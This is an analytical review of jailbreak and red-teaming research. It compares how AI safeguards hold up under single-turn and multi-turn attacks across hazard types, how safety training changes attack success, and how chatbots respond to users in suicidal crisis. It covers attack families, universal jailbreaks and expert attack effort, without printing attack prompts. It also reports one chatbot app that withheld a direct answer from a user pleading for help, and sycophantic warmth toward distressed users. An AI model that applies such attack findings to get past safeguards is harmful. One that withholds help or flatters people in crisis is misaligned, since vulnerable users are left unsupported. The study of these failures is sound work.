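The plain rate for violent crimes is based on only three unsafe replies out of 192. Treating the replies as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.3% to 4.5%, but the real uncertainty is greater because eight models answered the same 24 prompts. Even so, the rate under attack is so much higher that chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Chance could easily explain why violent crimes had a lower plain rate than weapons, since the difference is only four replies.

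Attacks had the largest effect on violent crimes and the second largest on weapons, whether measured as a difference in percentage points, a ratio of unsafe-response rates or an odds ratio.

The low starting rates matter more. An attack can turn a safe reply into an unsafe one, but it can also confuse a model that would otherwise have given a harmful answer. If *a* is the share of safe replies that become unsafe and *b* is the share of unsafe replies that become safe, then

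rate under attack = (1 − plain rate) × *a* + plain rate × (1 − *b*).

Suppose attacks make 16% of safe replies unsafe (*a*) and 80% of unsafe replies safe (*b*), whatever the hazard. The share of unsafe replies would rise from 1.56% to 16.1% for violent crimes and fall from 20.31% to 16.8% for sexual content. These invented values of *a* and *b* give results close to the measured ones, even though they make both hazards equally vulnerable. The difference is a form of the floor effect, because violent crimes had almost no unsafe replies for an attack to make safe, while sexual content had many.

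An 80% value for *b* is high, but some unsafe replies would have been safe on a second run even without an attack. Maple and colleagues do not report how many replies moved in each direction, so the table cannot show whether attacks work better on violent crimes or whether those prompts started lower.

### How the researchers chose the prompts

MLCommons ran about 12,000 practice prompts on 12 screening models. For each hazard, the researchers kept the prompts that had drawn at least two unsafe replies, ranked them by how many models had answered safely, and took the top 75. Two reviewers then picked 24, favouring short, direct prompts with a clear harmful aim.

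This selection gives attacks some safe behaviour to break down, but it also makes the hazards more alike before any attack. It removes prompts that every screening model handled safely, which are probably most common in the best protected hazards. It also ranks last the prompts that most models failed, which are probably most common in the worst protected hazards. The test may therefore compare some of the harder weapons prompts with some of the easier sexual content prompts. The attack success rate for weapons requests in general might be lower than the 17.85% in the table.

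The prompts' unsafe-response rates also changed considerably between screening and the main test. During screening, every selected prompt drew unsafe responses at a rate of at least two in twelve (16.7%). In the main test, the rate without an attack was 11.08% overall and only 1.56% for violent crimes. Some of the fall is probably regression to the mean, and some may reflect differences between the screening models and the test models. The fall does not bias the gap between the plain and attacked rates, provided that both sets of replies were new. But it suggests that many of the violent-crime prompts passed screening because of an unlucky reply, a mistake by the judge or an unusually weak model.

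The preference for clear prompts also excludes concealed hazards. Wintermute and colleagues' concealed biological hazards were dangerous because they looked like normal laboratory work. A model's performance on clearly harmful requests is weak evidence of how well it protects against such hazards, with or without an attack.

### How much the judge could explain

Maple and colleagues checked their judge against 859 replies that people had labelled. It rated 16.4% of the unsafe replies as safe and 37.9% of the safe replies as unsafe. If these error rates applied to the benchmark itself, one could use them to correct the results.

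Let *p* be the true unsafe-response rate and *q* the rate the judge reports. FN is the share of unsafe replies it misses, and FP is the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. The judge's reported rate combines the unsafe replies it catches with its false alarms:

*q* = *p* × (1 − FN) + (1 − *p*) × FP.

Solving for the true rate gives

*p* = (*q* − FP) / (1 − FN − FP).

For violent crimes under attack, this is (0.1667 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about −46%. For intellectual property, it is (0.2266 − 0.379) / 0.457, or about −33%. A rate cannot be negative, so the published error rates cannot describe how the judge performed on the benchmark replies. A judge that wrongly flagged 37.9% of safe replies would flag 37.9% of replies even if all of them were safe, but no hazard in the table had a rate above 22.66%.

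The labelled replies were probably harder to judge than the benchmark replies, many of which are flat refusals that a judge should rarely mistake for harmful answers. The labelled set also came from only 15 prompts. Nine people rated 40 of its replies, and a single reviewer labelled the rest. The judge's error rates on the benchmark are therefore unknown, but the results put a limit on them.

If a judge flags unsafe replies more often than safe ones, its false-alarm rate (the share of safe replies it wrongly flags) cannot exceed the share of all replies it flags. For the least successful group of attacks, the judge flagged 12.0% of replies. If its false-alarm rate was the same for every attack and hazard, that rate was therefore at most 12%. The table below keeps the published miss rate of 16.4% and compares the results for a false-alarm rate of 12% with those for a rate of zero.

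| Hazard under attack | Reported rate | True rate if FP is 0% | True rate if FP is 12% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 16.67% | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Intellectual property | 22.66% | 27.1% | 14.9% |

Under the second assumption, the unsafe-response rate for violent crimes is less than half the rate for intellectual property, so requests about violent crimes keep much of their extra protection under attack. Under the first, the two rates are much closer in relative terms. The judge therefore strongly affects whether attacks appear to even out unsafe-response rates across hazards.

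Judge error alone could produce similar rates across hazards. If a judge wrongly flagged 15% of safe replies under attack, every hazard would have a reported rate of about 15% even if no attack worked. The errors would have to increase under attack, because the reported rate for violent crimes was only 1.56% on plain prompts. This is plausible because Maple and colleagues found that replies to attacks were harder to judge.

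Judge errors that were equal across all attacks and hazards would not fully explain the result, though. With the 12% limit, the reported range of 7.9 points between hazards would mean a true range of about 11 points, still well below the 18.75 points on plain prompts. The rate for violent crimes would still have risen by about five points. Judge errors that varied between hazards could explain more, and human labels for a sample of plain and attacked replies from each hazard would show how much.

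The differences between attacks make it less likely that judging errors alone explain the results. Two groups of attacks produced average unsafe-response rates of 35.7% and 32.8%, while four others ranged from 12.0% to 14.9%. The judge may have been less accurate on some kinds of reply, but to create this gap through errors alone, it would have had to wrongly mark far more replies as unsafe in the two strongest groups.

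### Why a large gap does not mean a weak safeguard

The resilience gap measures an attack's effect on a system with its safeguards in place. To find a safeguard's effect under attack, a tester would also need to attack a version of the system without that safeguard.

Maple and colleagues did not test unprotected versions of their eight models, so their results cannot show for which hazards the safeguards prevented the most unsafe replies under attack. For example, an unprotected model under attack might give unsafe replies to 80% of weapons requests and 40% of requests for sexual content. If safety fine-tuning cut both rates to 18%, it would prevent 62 unsafe replies per hundred weapons requests and 22 per hundred requests for sexual content. Weapons could still have the larger resilience gap if the protected model refused nearly all plain weapons requests but fewer of the plain requests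 for sexual content.

A small gap can also be a bad sign. A model that gives a harmful answer to every request has a gap of zero, because an attack cannot make it worse. A model that refuses everything also has a gap of zero, which is why Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety and resilience scores alongside measures of capability.

### Models that became safer under attack

Three of the eight models had a negative gap, meaning they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than on plain prompts. They were Google's Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6. GPT-OSS 120B had a small positive gap of 3.3 points.

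Maple and colleagues suggest several reasons, which have different implications for safety:

- The model may fail to understand the altered request. Its harmless reply then reflects a lack of ability, and a more capable successor could be less safe.
- The judge may fail to understand the reply and pass a harmful one as safe. The improvement would then exist only in the scores.
- The model may recognise the attack and refuse. This is real protection, but if it depends on familiar features of the attack and not on the harmful request, it may not work against a new attack.
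- The settings that control how a model chooses its words may have affected the result.

The published results do not distinguish between these explanations, which MLCommons plans to investigate in its next version. Testers could separate some of them by applying the same attacks to harmless requests. A model that also refuses those is reacting to how a request looks, which would protect grave and minor subjects alike but cause over-refusal. People could catch the judge's mistakes by checking the replies that look harmless.

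The three smallest models had an average gap of about 21 points. Since the average for all eight was 7.57, the five larger ones must have averaged close to zero. Almost all of the overall rise therefore comes from these three, one of which the researchers had also used when choosing their attack settings. The table of hazards pools the models' results, so a larger model could have kept its protection against weapons requests even though the pooled rate for weapons rose by 14 points. MLCommons does not publish each model's results by hazard because it cannot yet give reliable margins of error.

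### A different order in the earlier version

MLCommons' previous test, *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), covered more models and found a different pattern. It tested 39 models on 1,200 plain prompts and attacked versions of the same prompts. All 39 became less safe under attack, and their overall unsafe-response rate rose from 20.1% to 39.9%.

In that test, plain prompts about some graver hazards drew unsafe responses more often than those about milder ones. The unsafe-response rate was 24.8% for violent crimes and 20.1% for indiscriminate weapons, compared with 11.1% for hate and 11.9% for intellectual property. Under attack, the rate rose by 19.3 points for violent crimes and 23.5 for weapons, less than the 25.7-point rise for hate. The five physical hazards averaged higher rates than the five nonphysical ones, both on plain prompts (22.4% versus 14.8%) and under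 attack (41.6% versus 37.7%).

The two tests used different models, prompts, attacks and judges, so the reversal in order does not show that developers have since improved protection on grave subjects. The earlier judge also missed 17.1% of unsafe replies and wrongly flagged 29.7% of safe ones. Still, the reversal makes it hard to treat the newer table as a general ranking of hazards.

Attacks narrowed the differences between hazards in both tests. In the earlier one, the difference between the safest and least safe hazard fell from 29.6 points to 13.0. Sexual content had the smallest gap both times, and suicide and self-harm had the second smallest. Those hazards also had the highest plain rates in the earlier test, so the others' lower starting points could explain much of this pattern too.

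### Results from commercial systems

Downloadable models are a poor guide to systems whose developers have built extra protection for particular hazards. Maple and colleagues expect systems with guardrails to resist attacks better than models alone. Expert testers who measured how long it takes to break the safeguards on commercial systems have found much larger differences between hazards.

In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute described testing one model on different kinds of harmful request. Getting past its safeguards took about five hours for a narrow set of biological misuse requests and about ten minutes for other harmful categories. Davies attributed the difference to companies' investment in protecting a few areas. The result directly supports the view that safeguards protect most where the harm would be gravest, though it concerns only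 one model and the times are approximate.

The AI Security Institute found that this kind of protection can improve quickly. It compared two leading systems released six months apart, looking for attacks that would get past the safeguards against biological misuse across many requests. Finding one took about 40 times as much expert effort on one system as on the other. The attacks performed similarly once found, so the stronger safeguards had made an attack much harder to find but not much less effective. A test that uses the same fixed attacks on every hazard, as MLCommons does, can miss this added difficulty.

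The extra effort matters most against people with limited time or skill. It matters less once someone shares a working attack, because others can use it without having to find their own. The Institute also cautions that compliance may not reflect the actual danger, because its measure did not cover whether the answers were accurate or usable by a novice.

Protection can also differ greatly between grave hazards. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models in July 2026 on five domains of threats: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. They tried 1,000 randomly assembled attacks and 500 guided by experts, and counted an attack as "universal" if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

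| Model | Universal attacks among 1,000 random ones | Universal attacks among 500 expert-guided ones |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |

Results differ greatly between companies, even though all of these hazards are grave. For the two models with no failures, the rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate of about 0.3% for random attacks of this kind. This limit does not apply to other attacks, including those that adapt to a model's replies, which Timm and colleagues excluded.

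Their comparison of two Grok versions comes closer to showing how protection differs by subject. Experts found ten universal attacks on biological requests in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, at least as many attacks succeeded against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3. The two versions may differ in many ways besides their safeguards, but the result suggests that a model can become safer on one grave subject without becoming safer on the others. For Grok and Gemini, random and expert-guided attacks also had very similar patterns of success across domains (correlation 0.93). Expertise mostly made attacks on the weak domains more effective and did not reveal other weak domains.

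The leaderboard covers only grave hazards, so it can't be used to compare safeguards against them with safeguards against minor ones. Timm and colleagues assume that safeguards against grave hazards are stronger because developers have worked hardest on biological weapons and cyberattacks. They therefore reason that a model that fails in those areas is probably vulnerable elsewhere. Davies' test supports their assumption for biology, but Grok's results show that it need not hold for every grave hazard.

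### Longer conversations

All of the MLCommons results come from single messages, and models can perform very differently when an attacker continues the conversation. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems* (2026) compared single-message and multi-message attacks on 15 commercial models. The change in success rate from single-message to multi-message attacks ranged from a fall of 34.74 percentage points to a rise of 55.25. According to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026), GPT-5.4's rate rose about ninefold, to nearly 25%, while all three versions of Amazon's Nova resisted attacks better in longer conversations.

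Turning on Grok 4.1 Fast's reasoning mode roughly halved its rate in longer conversations, from 88%. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, but both the falls and the rises suggest that a single-message test is a poor substitute for one with several messages.

Grave subjects may lose some of their protection over a long conversation. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weakened under sustained pressure in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The article gives no rates for those hazards or for milder ones, so it doesn't show whether protection weakened more for grave subjects.

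## What models with and without safety training show

Measuring how much safety training protects a model under attack requires a version of the model without that training, and few suitable pairs are public. The Llama 2 and Gemma pairs that Qi and colleagues compared differ in much more than safety. *Risk Under Pressure* tested attacks on two models whose public versions are more closely matched. Alibaba's small model Qwen3-4B has a version with extra safety training, and the Allen Institute for AI published its Tulu 3 model after each stage of training.

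### Measuring the effort an attack needs

If a tester allows ten attempts, a model that complies on the first gets the same score as one that complies on the tenth. *Risk Under Pressure* therefore measures how much effort an attack takes as well as whether it succeeds. The idea comes from computer security, where the "work factor" is the effort needed to break into a system. A breakable system may still be safe in practice if breaking it takes more effort than the result is worth.

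The researchers gave each attack up to ten steps per prompt and stopped when a judge model marked an answer as unsafe. For each number of steps λ, they calculated

risk(λ) = prompts that drew an unsafe answer within λ steps ÷ all prompts,

along with the average computing used per prompt up to that step. Their main measure is the computing used when risk first reaches 50%. If an attack never gets that far in ten steps, they record the cost as infinite.

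Computing is measured in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. A model uses roughly 2 × *N* × *L* operations to process a text, where *N* is its number of parameters and *L* is the length of the text in tokens. A 300-token answer from a model with four billion parameters therefore takes about 2.4 TFLOPs. The total also includes the judge's computing and any that the attack itself needs.

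This measure makes larger models look safer than they are, because each step of an attack takes more compute on a larger model, even if the model resists no better. The compute needed for a gradient-based attack rose 20-fold from the smallest to the largest Qwen2.5 model tested, but the largest model was also about 15 times the size of the smallest. Success rates, which don't have this problem, fell from 99% to 73% for gradient-based attacks and only from 99% to 94% for template-based ones. Comparing two versions of one model avoids most of this problem, though a version that writes longer answers will still look harder to attack.

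The absolute compute figures are less reliable than the comparisons. One run of the judge would take about 32 TFLOPs by the paper's own formula and stated text lengths, which is more than the total reported for some entire attacks. The attacks also needed little computing. Attacking 200 prompts took between half an hour and ten hours on one graphics processor, or at most about three minutes per prompt. The AI Security Institute's measure, hours of expert work, is more informative about commercial systems because it includes the skill and time that compute figures leave out.

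### Qwen3-4B before and after extra safety training

Qwen3-4B was already a finished chat model that refused some harmful requests, so the comparison measures only the effect of added safety training. The Qwen team describes the added training in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025). The model wrote eight answers to each of many harmful prompts, and two other models scored the answers for safety and helpfulness. A safe answer received its helpfulness score, a refusal at most −5, and an unsafe answer at most −10.

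The team penalised refusals because the model, when rewarded for safety alone, refused more than 95% of the time, although one judge rated 99.7% of its answers as safe. With the mixed reward, the refusal rate fell from 12.9% to 5.3% when the model answered without writing out its reasoning. The share of unsafe answers to 2,000 harmful prompts still fell, from 52.5% to 13.5% according to one judge and from 35.3% to 1.9% according to another. The model had evidently learned to answer many harmful prompts safely without refusing. However, the test prompts came from the same collection as the training prompts, which made this a favourable test.

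The attacks in *Risk Under Pressure* gave less consistent results. The table shows their success rates within ten steps on two sets of harmful prompts, HarmBench (200 prompts) and JailbreakBench (100), and the computing needed to reach a 50% success rate on HarmBench.

| Attack family | HarmBench success, original | HarmBench success, safety-trained | Computing to reach 50%, original | Computing to reach 50%, safety-trained | JailbreakBench success, original → safety-trained |
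|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based | 36% | 67% | never reached | 189.0 TFLOPs | 28% → 63% |
| Iterative | 98% | 75% | 31.3 TFLOPs | 44.8 TFLOPs | 96% → 74% |
| Template-based | 86% | 83% | 21.2 TFLOPs | 24.5 TFLOPs | 83% → 84% |

On HarmBench, the conditional effect of the extra training was to add 23 points of protection against iterative attacks and 3 points against template-based ones, but to remove 31 points against gradient-based ones. Template-based attacks succeeded about as often as before but needed 16% more computing to reach the halfway mark. The original model resisted iterative attacks better at first, and the safety-trained model did better only as the attacker used more computing.

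The training therefore helped most against the attack that had succeeded most often, and it made the one that had succeeded least often more effective. But three attacks on one model are far too few to establish a relationship between baseline risk and how well the training protects.

### Why one attack worked better after the training

The researchers attribute the reversal to mismatched generalisation. The safety training used prompts in ordinary language, while gradient-based attacks search for inputs unlike anything in that training. This would explain why the training failed to help, but not why the model became so much easier to attack.

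The penalty for refusing may have contributed. If the original model resisted these attacks mainly by refusing, training that discouraged refusals could have weakened that defence. The Qwen team also trained a version on safety alone. If that version resists gradient-based attacks much better than the released one, the penalty is a likely cause.

It is also possible that almost any further training would have had this effect. Testing that would require a third version of the model, trained for just as long but only on helpfulness.

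Some of the reversal could come from the judge. Its instructions allowed a verdict of "safe" only if the model refused or responded to a clearly harmless reading of the request. This rule may count against a model trained to give safe answers instead of refusing. The judge also made mistakes. In the paper's example of a successful iterative attack, the answer labeled "unsafe" is a guide to downloading and sharing open-source software. But the judge scored all three attacks, and the safety-trained model did much better than the original on one of them, so a general bias against the safety-trained model cannot explain the whole pattern.

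Chance variation in the attacks is unlikely to explain the reversal. The researchers ran each attack ten times with different random seeds, and the HarmBench success rates in the table have margins of error of two points or less. The reversal also appeared on JailbreakBench, although some of its prompts come from HarmBench. However, every run used the same safety-trained model, so the repeats do not show how much results would vary if the training were repeated. When Fraser and colleagues repeated a different kind of training with new seeds, results differed by as much as nine points. If the Qwen team repeated its training, the reversal might be smaller or conceivably disappear.

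The results are strong evidence that this model became easier to attack in one way, but they are weak evidence about safety training in general. The practical danger is also limited. Gradient-based attacks need access to a model's parameters, and anyone with that access could download the original Qwen3-4B instead. An attacker can develop the attack on one model and use it on another, but when the researchers tried this on the larger Qwen3-8B, it succeeded on only 15% of HarmBench prompts and 6% of JailbreakBench prompts.

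### Protection lost in later training

Tulu 3 shows how resistance to attack changed during a model's development. Its developers trained an original Llama 3.1 model first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on pairs of answers in which one was preferable (preference training), and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check (reinforcement learning). The table shows attack success within ten steps on HarmBench.

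| Version of Tulu 3 | Gradient-based | Iterative | Template-based |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| After preference training | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first stage gave the most protection, and the later ones removed much of it. After the last stage, the model was still safer than the original under every attack, but its protection against template-based attacks had shrunk from 50 points to 10. Reaching 50% with a template-based attack also took less compute, 25.7 TFLOPs after the last stage compared with 52.4 after the first. Results on JailbreakBench were similar.

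The final version of Tulu 3 was modestly safer than the original, but an intermediate version was much safer than both. Comparing only the original and final versions would miss this decline. The last two training stages were not mainly about safety, so their effect is closer to the damage that Fraser and colleagues found from ordinary further training. *Risk Under Pressure* suggests that the preference data contained too few attacks and that rewards for correct answers did little to reinforce refusals, but it did not test either explanation. The decline makes it more plausible that further training of any kind contributed to Qwen3-4B's reversal.

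### Uneven gains across types of harm

The researchers also used template-based attacks to compare the two Qwen3-4B versions by type of harm. On HarmBench, the extra safety training helped most with harassment and bullying, misinformation, and general harm, and helped little or not at all with the rest. Attacks on the safety-trained version needed about five times as much computing to succeed half the time on harassment prompts as on cybercrime prompts. Because this figure leaves out the other version, it shows where protection remained weak but not where the training helped least.

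Some types of harm seemed to become easier to exploit, based on a second measure, average efficiency, which is meant to show how much success an attacker gets per unit of computing. The measure is hard to interpret because the published formula would give an average success rate, while the published values are per TFLOP. The paper is also inconsistent about which types got worse. Its text lists cybercrime, illegal activities, and chemical and biological weapons and drugs, but a chart caption lists misinformation instead of the chemical and biological category.

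Only cybercrime and illegal activities appear in both lists. On JailbreakBench, disinformation was among the categories that improved most, which makes the text more likely to be right about misinformation. Privacy, fraud, hacking and government decision-making got worse. Hacking is therefore the clearest case of a serious harm for which the training did little or backfired.

Safety training had almost no overall effect on template-based attacks, so small negative results in some categories would be unsurprising even if the training worked equally well on all of them. HarmBench averages only about 33 prompts per category, and JailbreakBench has ten.

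These results also provide little evidence on whether developers can strengthen safeguards on high-risk subjects by focusing on them, because the Qwen team's reward gave those subjects no extra weight. An unsafe answer could score at most −10, whether it contained an insult or instructions for a weapon. By contrast, OpenAI's reward for GPT-5 penalised severe violations more than minor ones.

### Whether uneven training data is the cause

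*Risk Under Pressure* attributes the uneven protection to uneven training data, saying that some types of harm receive more than three times as much coverage as others. It cites *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) for this, but that paper counted prompts in ten existing test sets and did not measure what developers use for training. In those test sets, requests about fraud were more than three times as common as requests about self-harm.

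Test sets might still resemble training data, since people who build either tend to think of the same harms. The results fit this explanation only partly. Xie and colleagues found few prompts about violations of personal information, which is consistent with the poor result for privacy. But they found that fraud and breaking into computer systems were over-represented, and the extra training apparently weakened protection against fraud and hacking on JailbreakBench. If coverage explained the results, those categories should have been among the best protected.

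A more direct check would be to count the types of harm in the Qwen team's own training prompts. That count should come after the team's filtering, which removed every prompt whose eight answers were all safe or all unsafe. If the original model gives an unsafe answer to a prompt with probability *p*, and its answers are independent, the chance that the filter removes the prompt is

*p*⁸ + (1 − *p*)⁸.

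This is less than 1% at *p* = 50%, 66% at 95%, and 92% at 99%. The prompts on which the original model failed most reliably were therefore the least likely to be in its safety training.

The filter makes sense because this kind of training compares better and worse answers to the same prompt, so eight equally bad answers provide almost no training signal. But the filter could leave the riskiest inputs with the least protection, even if every type of harm were equally common in the data. How much this matters depends on how well the training carries over to prompts like those the filter removed. In the Qwen team's own test, one judge rated 1.9% of answers unsafe, which suggests the training carried over well, but another rated 13.5% unsafe, which suggests it carried over less well.

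### Whether categories with more failures gain more

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, published results for ten categories of harm that allow a simple check of whether the worst protected ones gain most. They compared two kinds of constrained training, which makes a model as helpful as possible while keeping the average harm score of its answers below a limit. In the older method, the weight on harm changes during training. The new one uses a fixed weight λ and maximises

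average helpfulness − λ × max(average harm score − limit, 0),

so the penalty applies only when the average harm score exceeds the limit. They also replaced the model that scores harm. The old scorer had learned by comparing pairs of answers and was far too suspicious. In a test on 1,000 answers, it marked 422 of the 466 safe ones as unsafe.

Human evaluators then checked how often each trained model gave an unsafe answer to 20 attack prompts in each category.

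| Category | Failures, older method | Failures, new method | Reduction | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malware and hacking | 12 | 2 | 10 | 83% |
| Fraud and deception | 11 | 2 | 9 | 82% |
| Disinformation | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Privacy | 10 | 2 | 8 | 80% |
| Sexual and adult content | 10 | 1 | 9 | 90% |
| Harassment and discrimination | 9 | 3 | 6 | 67% |
| Expert advice | 8 | 1 | 7 | 88% |
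| Physical harm | 8 | 1 | 7 | 88% |
| Government decision-making | 6 | 1 | 5 | 83% |
| Economic harm | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| All categories | 86 | 17 | 69 | 80% |

The number of failures generally fell more in categories that had more under the older method. Malware had ten fewer failures, while economic harm had the same number as before. This pattern was almost inevitable, because every category ended with between one and three failures. The share of failures removed did not follow the same pattern, and was between 80% and 90% for eight of the ten categories.

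Most of the differences in the starting counts could also be chance. The older method failed on 47% of prompts in the nine categories other than economic harm. If that were the true rate in each of them, counts from 6 to 12 out of 20 would not be unusual. Only economic harm clearly started lower, so the table mostly shows one low-risk category with little room to improve.

Both models had already received safety training, so the table shows the benefit of replacing one method with another. It cannot show which categories were riskiest with no safeguard, or whether the older method had already fixed most failures in some of them. For example, economic harm may have started at two failures because the model was safe on that subject before any safety training, or because the older method had fixed most of the failures there.

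The origin of the prompts is unclear too. Pandit and colleagues say they used JailbreakBench and that it contains 200 attack prompts, but *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) says it has 100 harmful requests and a separate set of harmless ones. Counting the harmless set as attacks would not easily explain the difference, because each category would still have only ten harmful prompts, and malware had twelve failures. The team's own data also included 200 prompts modelled on JailbreakBench. If the new harm scorer was trained on some of these, the test may have been easier for the new method than an independent one would be.

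Another experiment in the same paper shows why it helps to change one part of the training at a time. With the older method, the model gave unsafe answers to 43% of the prompts. Changing only the penalty lowered this to 32.5%, and changing only the harm scorer lowered it to 29%. Changing both lowered it to 8.5%, a larger improvement than the two separate gains added together. Comparing only the old and new methods would have shown the total gain, but not that each part worked much better alongside the other.

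*Safety Mid-Training* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with an untreated model. It tested the small model Qwen3-1.7B with and without an added safety stage before the usual fine-tuning. When that stage used safety material the model had generated itself, the average attack success rate on nine benchmarks fell from 30.3% to 12.5%. The rate fell most on the benchmark where it started highest, from 71.3% to 23.3%, and least on the one where it started lowest, from 5.3% to 1.0%. But the relative reduction was smaller on the first benchmark (67%) than on the second (81%).

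When the safety material came from Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead, the average fell only to 26.9%, and attacks became more successful on three of the nine benchmarks. The benchmark with the highest starting rate barely improved, from 71.3% to 69.7%. The added stage could therefore help that benchmark a great deal or hardly at all, depending on the material. The results are broken down by benchmark, not by type of harm, so they do not show whether protection improved more against more harmful requests.

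## Whether safeguards hold for people in crisis

OpenAI wrote in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges than in long ones. It cited recent cases of people who had used ChatGPT during acute crises. It gave the example of a model that correctly points to a suicide hotline when someone first mentions intent, but after many messages gives an answer that goes against its safeguards.

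Families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that chatbots encouraged relatives who later died by suicide. Both companies deny the claims, Digital Trends reports in *AI chatbots are safer than before*. The lawsuits can't show how often safeguards fail, but they concern a different high risk from the attacks in the MLCommons and Qwen tests, because the person in danger is the user, who may not be trying to get past a safeguard.

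### Why refusing is not enough

Someone thinking about suicide needs support, and a refusal that withholds dangerous details may do nothing to provide it.

OpenAI treats users who may harm others differently from users in danger themselves. In *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), the company says it bans users who plan violence and notifies the police when a threat to others is imminent and credible. When users are in distress, ChatGPT is supposed to calm the situation, refer them to local crisis services and encourage them to contact a professional or someone they trust. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy.

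Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, found a case where caution went wrong. They sent Grok's app a message written as if by someone who was having suicidal thoughts and wanted advice. The app gave no direct answer in any of 100 runs, though the underlying model always did when used without the app. The app gave direct answers at least 98% of the time to four other questions that clinicians had put in the same risk category, none of which was a plea for help. Some of the indirect replies to the plea may still have included a hotline number.

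A hotline number is often not enough. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk* (Zuromski, Meagher and colleagues, 2026) cites interviews with adults who had used chatbots in a crisis. None reported calling a crisis line the chatbot had suggested, and some found the suggestion distressing. The paper also cites a study in which only 4% of chatbots' responses to suicide-related questions contained evidence-based prevention content. Zuromski and colleagues work at Crisis Text Line, which offers human support by text, so they have a professional interest in how chatbots compare with human support. Still, a test that counts every refusal as safe will overrate a chatbot that gives people in crisis nothing useful.

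### Why protection could weaken as a conversation goes on

OpenAI said that parts of a model's safety training may degrade as a conversation gets longer, but did not explain why. Several mechanisms are possible, and the evidence for each is incomplete.

Long conversations may differ from the examples used in safety fine-tuning. This would be another case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described. The explanation is plausible if most training examples are short, but outsiders can't check without knowing what OpenAI trained on.

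The surrounding text may also hide warning signs, as harmless documents sometimes did in She and colleagues' tests of guardrails. A long chat about homework or music might have a similar effect. But a guardrail that reads only the latest message misses anything the user said earlier. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a primer on how companies handle the subject, says that all the companies it discusses have filters that respond to words in a single message or reply.

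Another possible cause is sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users. The primer warns that it can give false validation to someone who is suicidal. Zuromski and colleagues describe tests in which chatbots rated possible replies to hypothetical patients. The chatbots overrated replies that sounded warm, even when suicide experts considered them inappropriate. These results show a bias towards warmth, but not that the bias grows during a conversation.

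A long conversation also gives a safeguard more chances to fail. If each reply has an independent 0.5% chance of being unsafe, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 2.5% in a conversation with five replies and 39% in one with a hundred. Testers need to say whether they are counting replies or conversations, because the risk per conversation rises with length even when the risk per reply stays the same.

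Safeguards may also fail late in a conversation because the messages become harder to handle. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) simulates users who become more distressed over 16 turns, with the most serious distress always in the last four. It varies how long users stay at each earlier stage, which can show whether the history matters. But a failure near the end could come from the length of the conversation or the seriousness of the final messages. Separating the two would require sending the same message early in one conversation and late in another.

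### Ordinary traffic and deliberately hard cases

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) reported tests of an updated GPT-5. More than 170 clinicians helped, including by writing ideal answers and rating responses. OpenAI measured how the update changed responses in real ChatGPT traffic, and also tested it on conversations chosen because they were likely to produce a bad response. It warned that error rates on these hard cases do not represent ordinary use.

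| Area | Users showing signs in a given week | Fall in undesired responses, real traffic | Acceptable responses on hard cases, earlier → updated GPT-5 | Fall in undesired responses on hard cases (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% |
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 0.15% | about 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% |

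These are OpenAI's own estimates, and an automated judge scored the hard cases. The figures for real traffic are relative reductions without starting rates, so the gain in percentage points can't be calculated. In relative terms, the update helped about as much on hard suicide cases as in real traffic, and more on hard cases in the other two areas. This is evidence that protection is not weakest on hard cases. However, if OpenAI chose those cases because the earlier GPT-5 had failed on them, regression to the mean would exaggerate the improvement.

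The earlier model's scores also fit the view that safeguards work best where developers have focused their effort. OpenAI had said in August that its first safeguards concentrated on acute self-harm, and the earlier GPT-5 did far better on suicide than on psychosis and mania. The test sets may differ in difficulty, but an independent audit also found problems with psychosis and mania. Across 810 simulated conversations with nine chatbots, concerning behaviour was most common when users showed signs of either condition, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns*.

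Clinicians who compared the updated GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o found smaller improvements than the automated judge found over the first GPT-5. They counted 52% fewer undesired answers on suicide and self-harm, 39% fewer on psychosis and other serious mental health problems, and 42% fewer on emotional reliance. OpenAI had described the first GPT-5 as already better than GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, so the gain over GPT-4o should have been larger. The clinicians and the automated judge scored different sets of responses, which could explain the discrepancy, but the automated scores may also be too generous.

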